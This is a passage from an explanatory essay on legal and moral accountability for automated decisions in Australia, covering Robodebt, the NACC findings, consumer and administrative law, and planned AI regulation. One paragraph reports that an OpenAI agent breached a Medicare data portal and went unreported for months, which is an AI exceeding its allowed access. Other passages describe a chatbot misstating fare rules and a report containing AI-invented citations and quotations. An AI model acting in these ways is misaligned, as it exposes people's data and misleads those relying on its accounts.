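Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and lives on benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She reports all this correctly. Averaging spreads her $26,000 over the whole year at $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150, the system calculates that she was overpaid 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = $425 each fortnight she was on benefits. It bills her for 13 × $425 = $5,525, although she owes nothing. Uneven earnings were common because many people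 on benefits had casual or seasonal work.

Before Robodebt, officers examined mismatches themselves, could require an employer to supply payroll records, and generally used averaging only as a last resort. Under Robodebt, the department left recipients to find the evidence, sometimes payslips from several years earlier, and enter it online. Officers had handled about 20,000 mismatches a year, while the scheme at its peak sent about 20,000 letters a week. If someone did not reply, the system could calculate a debt and add a 10% fee without anyone looking at the file. The department no longer had officers check cases before the system acted and relied on people to object afterwards, but its early letters did not include the scheme's helpline number.

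### Why warnings did not stop it

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that averaging of this kind did not comply with it. Yet the 2015 submission to Cabinet did not explain that the plan relied on averaging, and said that no change in the law was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while the submission was being prepared.

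A second chance came in 2017, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme. NACC found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and better service but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful, and officials then cited the report to defend the scheme. In August 2018 an outside law firm gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful. The department never had the advice finalised, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

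Tribunal rulings did not stop Robodebt either. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions, ruled against the government five times. Each time, the department accepted the result for that person and did not appeal. Rulings at his level were private, while an appeal would have led to a published one, so each ruling cancelled one debt and did not affect the others. According to The New Daily (2024), Carney testified that he lost his post after these rulings. The fictional insurer would be doing much the same if it paid every claimant who went to the ombudsman but kept refusing identical roof claims from others.

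The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt under it in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone.

### What consequences followed

SBS, an Australian public broadcaster, reported that Robodebt collected more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people between 2016 and 2019 and was linked to several suicides. SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog* gives a lower figure of $721 million, the amount the government first announced it would refund. The government added $112 million in compensation to settle a class action, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further $475 million. Because both cases settled, no court decided whether the government had owed the recipients a duty of care.

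Consequences for individuals were slower and milder. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had left.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the NACC. The NACC received the referrals on 6 July 2023 and announced 11 months later that it would not investigate (Robertson, 2025, *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission*). SBS reported that the NACC's inspector then found that the head of the NACC had ties to one of the six and had not adequately withdrawn from the decision. The NACC then decided to investigate, took evidence from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. Those four included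 Scott Morrison, a former prime minister and social services minister, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

The NACC will not refer either case to prosecutors. Key admissions and statements from the investigation are not admissible in criminal proceedings, and the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that the admissible evidence could not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt.

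Both findings were about misleading other officials. Neither official engaged in corrupt conduct merely by running an unlawful scheme or by failing to check whether it was lawful. SBS reported the complaint that department heads and ministers "have not been held accountable". The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's recommendations, at least in principle, according to its *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*.

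### What existing Australian law supplies

Australia has no general AI Act. The law firm Baker McKenzie says the country has relied mainly on voluntary guidance and on laws that apply to any technology. The 300 people whose roof claims the fictional insurer wrongly refused would still have several ways to hold it responsible under those laws.

The simplest legal route is contract law. An insurer that has promised to pay for storm damage breaks that promise if it refuses a valid claim, whether a model, an officer or a typing error caused the refusal. The claimant has to prove that a storm damaged the roof, but does not have to explain how the model works or show that anyone was careless. Insurers also owe their customers a duty of utmost good faith, and since 2022 they have had to handle claims "efficiently, honestly and fairly" as a licensed financial service.

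Consumer law bans misleading conduct, even when nobody intended to mislead. In 2022 the Federal Court ordered the hotel-comparison company Trivago to pay $44.7 million over an algorithm that chose which offers to highlight. Trivago had presented itself as a way to find the cheapest rooms, but the algorithm gave weight to how much booking sites paid Trivago. In about two thirds of listings, a cheaper offer was available. A separate Act similarly bans misleading conduct in financial services. The fictional insurer could breach that Act by telling claimants that their policy excludes damage the policy covers.

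A negligence claim can help people who have no contract with the company. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it fell short of reasonable care, and that this caused their loss. A tenant hurt by a falling ceiling after the insurer wrongly refused the landlord's claim may struggle to show that the insurer owed them a duty of care. The insurer's records of sampling, alerts and overrides would be important evidence of whether it took reasonable care.

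Company directors must act with reasonable care and diligence. In the Centro case of 2011, the Federal Court held that directors had breached this duty by approving accounts that classified about $2 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had to read and understand the accounts themselves, and could not rely entirely on managers and auditors. A director who has seen only a vendor's summary of an AI system might face a similar argument. But directors have a specific legal duty to approve the accounts and no such duty to understand an AI system. The duty of care is also owed to the company, so a successful case would not compensate the people the system harmed.

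Administrative law applies to government. A person can ask a tribunal to remake a decision, or ask a court whether it was lawful, as Amato did. The insurer's customers cannot use these routes, but people wrongly refused disaster payments by an agency can, provided the agency has made a decision.

### Is an automated letter a decision?

A taxpayer lost because of that condition in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). A tax officer entered information into a template and did not check the letter the system produced. The letter said Pintarich could settle his debt, including interest, if he paid about $839,000 by a certain date. He paid, but the tax office then said he still owed interest.

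The Full Federal Court ruled for the tax office, two to one. The majority held that a decision requires both a conclusion reached through a mental process and an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but the officer had never concluded that the tax office should waive the interest. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology because machines can now carry out part or all of the process without human thought. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

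The ruling could let an agency disown a promise made in its own letter, as the tax office did, and could leave a person refused by a fully automated system with no decision to challenge. Its reach is limited because it concerned one provision of tax law, and some Acts expressly treat a computer's decision as the official's, as social security law already did during Robodebt. Where no such provision exists, an agency can reduce the risk by having an official make the decision and record that they did.

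### Air Canada's chatbot and Deloitte's report

A Canadian tribunal took a stricter view of a private company's automated statements. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page of the website ruled out such refunds after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

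Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A small-claims ruling from British Columbia does not bind Australian courts, but a different result would be hard to defend if an insurer's chatbot misstated the terms of its flood cover.

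Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government in 2025 for a report containing AI-generated errors. The report, which cost about $440,000, reviewed a system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found references to publications that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from the court's ruling in Amato's Robodebt case. Deloitte's corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and the firm gave up its final instalment. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

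The refund was a settlement, so it created no legal rule. But Deloitte answered for the errors as its own, as Air Canada had to. The case also shows the limits of using refunds to enforce oversight, since the errors had passed through both Deloitte and the department before an outside reader found them.

### Law in force and law still planned

The next change takes effect on 10 December 2026, when organisations covered by the Privacy Act must begin disclosing certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. According to Neely (2026), in *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*, the duty covers computer programs that make, or materially inform, decisions significantly affecting people's rights or interests. The policy must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* states that the duty covers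 ordinary software as well as AI, and may apply even where a person makes the final decision. The fictional insurer therefore cannot rely on having an officer approve every refusal to avoid the duty.

A policy that omits required content can lead to penalties of up to $66,000 even if nobody has complained or suffered harm, according to Neely. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), reviewed the policies of about 60 organisations this year and found that a significant proportion did not comply. On 3 December, OAIC (2026) announced the first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers. The duty is modest, because a claimant will be able to learn that an insurer uses a program to help decide claims but will gain no right to an explanation of her own refusal or to have a person reconsider it.

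The other main reforms are still proposals.

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Enacted in 2024; applies from 10 December 2026 | Organisations and agencies under the Privacy Act |
| Second round of privacy reform | Draft legislation; consultation closed in September | Organisations under the Privacy Act |
| Government framework for automated decisions | Promised in July; still in development | Federal agencies |
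| Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill | Introduced by an independent MP in September; not passed | Federal agencies |
| Digital duty of care | Draft bill | AI and other digital companies |
| Australian Standards for AI | Announced in July; legislation planned for early 2027 | Large data centres and AI developers |

The rules on federal agencies matter most for people in the position of Robodebt's victims. In July, three years after the Royal Commission reported, ministers promised in the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* to develop a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament who had called for stronger regulation when the NACC published its findings, introduced her own bill in September. OPAX's machine-written summary of the *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency)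 Bill 2026* lists risk assessments, explanations for affected people, a human override for high-risk uses, a public register and audits by the Ombudsman. A register and audits could have exposed Robodebt's income averaging earlier, but officials misled the Ombudsman about the scheme, so an audit would also need access to the department's files. Bills from independent members seldom become law without government support.

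The Australian Standards for AI began mainly as rules for infrastructure. In July, the Australian Government promised in *AI in Australia's interests* to set legal duties on power and water for large data centres, and to protect writers and artists whose work developers use to train AI. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) reports that the September consultation added safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training the most advanced models.

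The plans grew after an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June and the government did not hear of it until September. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for AI companies, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). A new regulator could penalise companies that breach safety obligations, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reform. One suggested offence would apply to a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct.

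All this mostly concerns developers. The government had planned ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses, which would have bound deployers too, but it shelved them in December 2025 (Johnson, 2025, *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*). Unless the 2027 legislation is broader than the announcements so far, an insurer that wrongly refuses roof claims will still answer mainly under contract, consumer and financial services law.

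### The responsibility gap

Under these laws, there is usually an identifiable organisation that has to pay. Whether any person deserves blame is a separate question, and philosophers have worried that nobody may deserve it when the system is one that learns.

*The Responsibility Gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. But a machine that learns as it operates can change its own rules, so its developer cannot fully predict its behaviour and its operator cannot fully control it. It would be unfair to blame either of them for what they could not foresee or prevent, and blaming the machine would achieve nothing. Matthias concludes that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

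One reply is that people can be responsible for a risk without predicting each result. The owner of an aggressive dog does not know whom it will bite, but she knows she should keep it on a lead. Likewise, the fictional insurer's managers could not have predicted that the system would mistake storm damage for wear, but they knew it would make some systematic mistakes. They still chose to use it and decided how many finished claims to check. Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, adds that holding people responsible includes not only blaming them but also demanding an explanation and expecting them to change what they do. A manager can explain what happened and change what she does even if she did not foresee the fault.

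A smaller gap may remain. If the insurer tested the system well, sampled its decisions and stopped it promptly, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the weeks a family still lost waiting for repairs. The same is true of some accidents that involve no machines, and the family still has a claim under the policy. Robodebt was not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because averaging was entirely predictable and lawyers had warned about it. Departments withheld information, divided the work and left advice in draft, which is why so few people faced consequences.

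### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), an anthropologist, described the opposite danger in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, although a light on their control panel had led them to think a stuck-open valve was closed.

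In Arizona in 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but it also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages.

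The driver's phone use is also a reason not to excuse operators automatically. If nobody blamed them, they would have less reason to pay attention, and some do ignore warnings they have the time and power to act on. Elish chose cases that illustrate a pattern, so they do not establish how common it is. In Robodebt, front-line staff did not take most of the blame, and the heaviest burden fell on recipients, who had to disprove debts they did not owe.

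An organisation that tries to close a responsibility gap can easily create a crumple zone. The fictional insurer, for example, might put an officer's name on every refusal so that somebody always answers for it. If it gives her no more time or authority, she will be blamed for mistakes she still cannot prevent.

### What the claims officer should answer for

Suppose an officer at the fictional insurer approves the refusal of a valid roof claim. The insurer owes the claimant the money no matter how carefully the officer worked. How much blame the officer deserves depends on the conditions she worked under.

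If she had 200 claims to finish that day, she had too little time to read this one and no way to see the other 299 wrong refusals. Disciplining her would make her a crumple zone. There is also no responsibility gap, because the head of claims set the target and could have had someone compare refusals by type of damage. The experiments on human reviewers make it hard for the insurer to argue that it reasonably expected her to catch the error.

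Now suppose she had 15 minutes, the authority to override the system, and a roofer's report at the top of the file attributing the damage to the storm, but she approved the refusal without opening the report. She is partly at fault, and her manager can fairly raise it with her. The head of claims must still explain to the board why nobody noticed the pattern.

The insurer can tell these situations apart only if it records how many claims each officer had to decide, how long she spent on each and what her screen showed. Without those records, her name on the refusal may be the only evidence of who made the decision.
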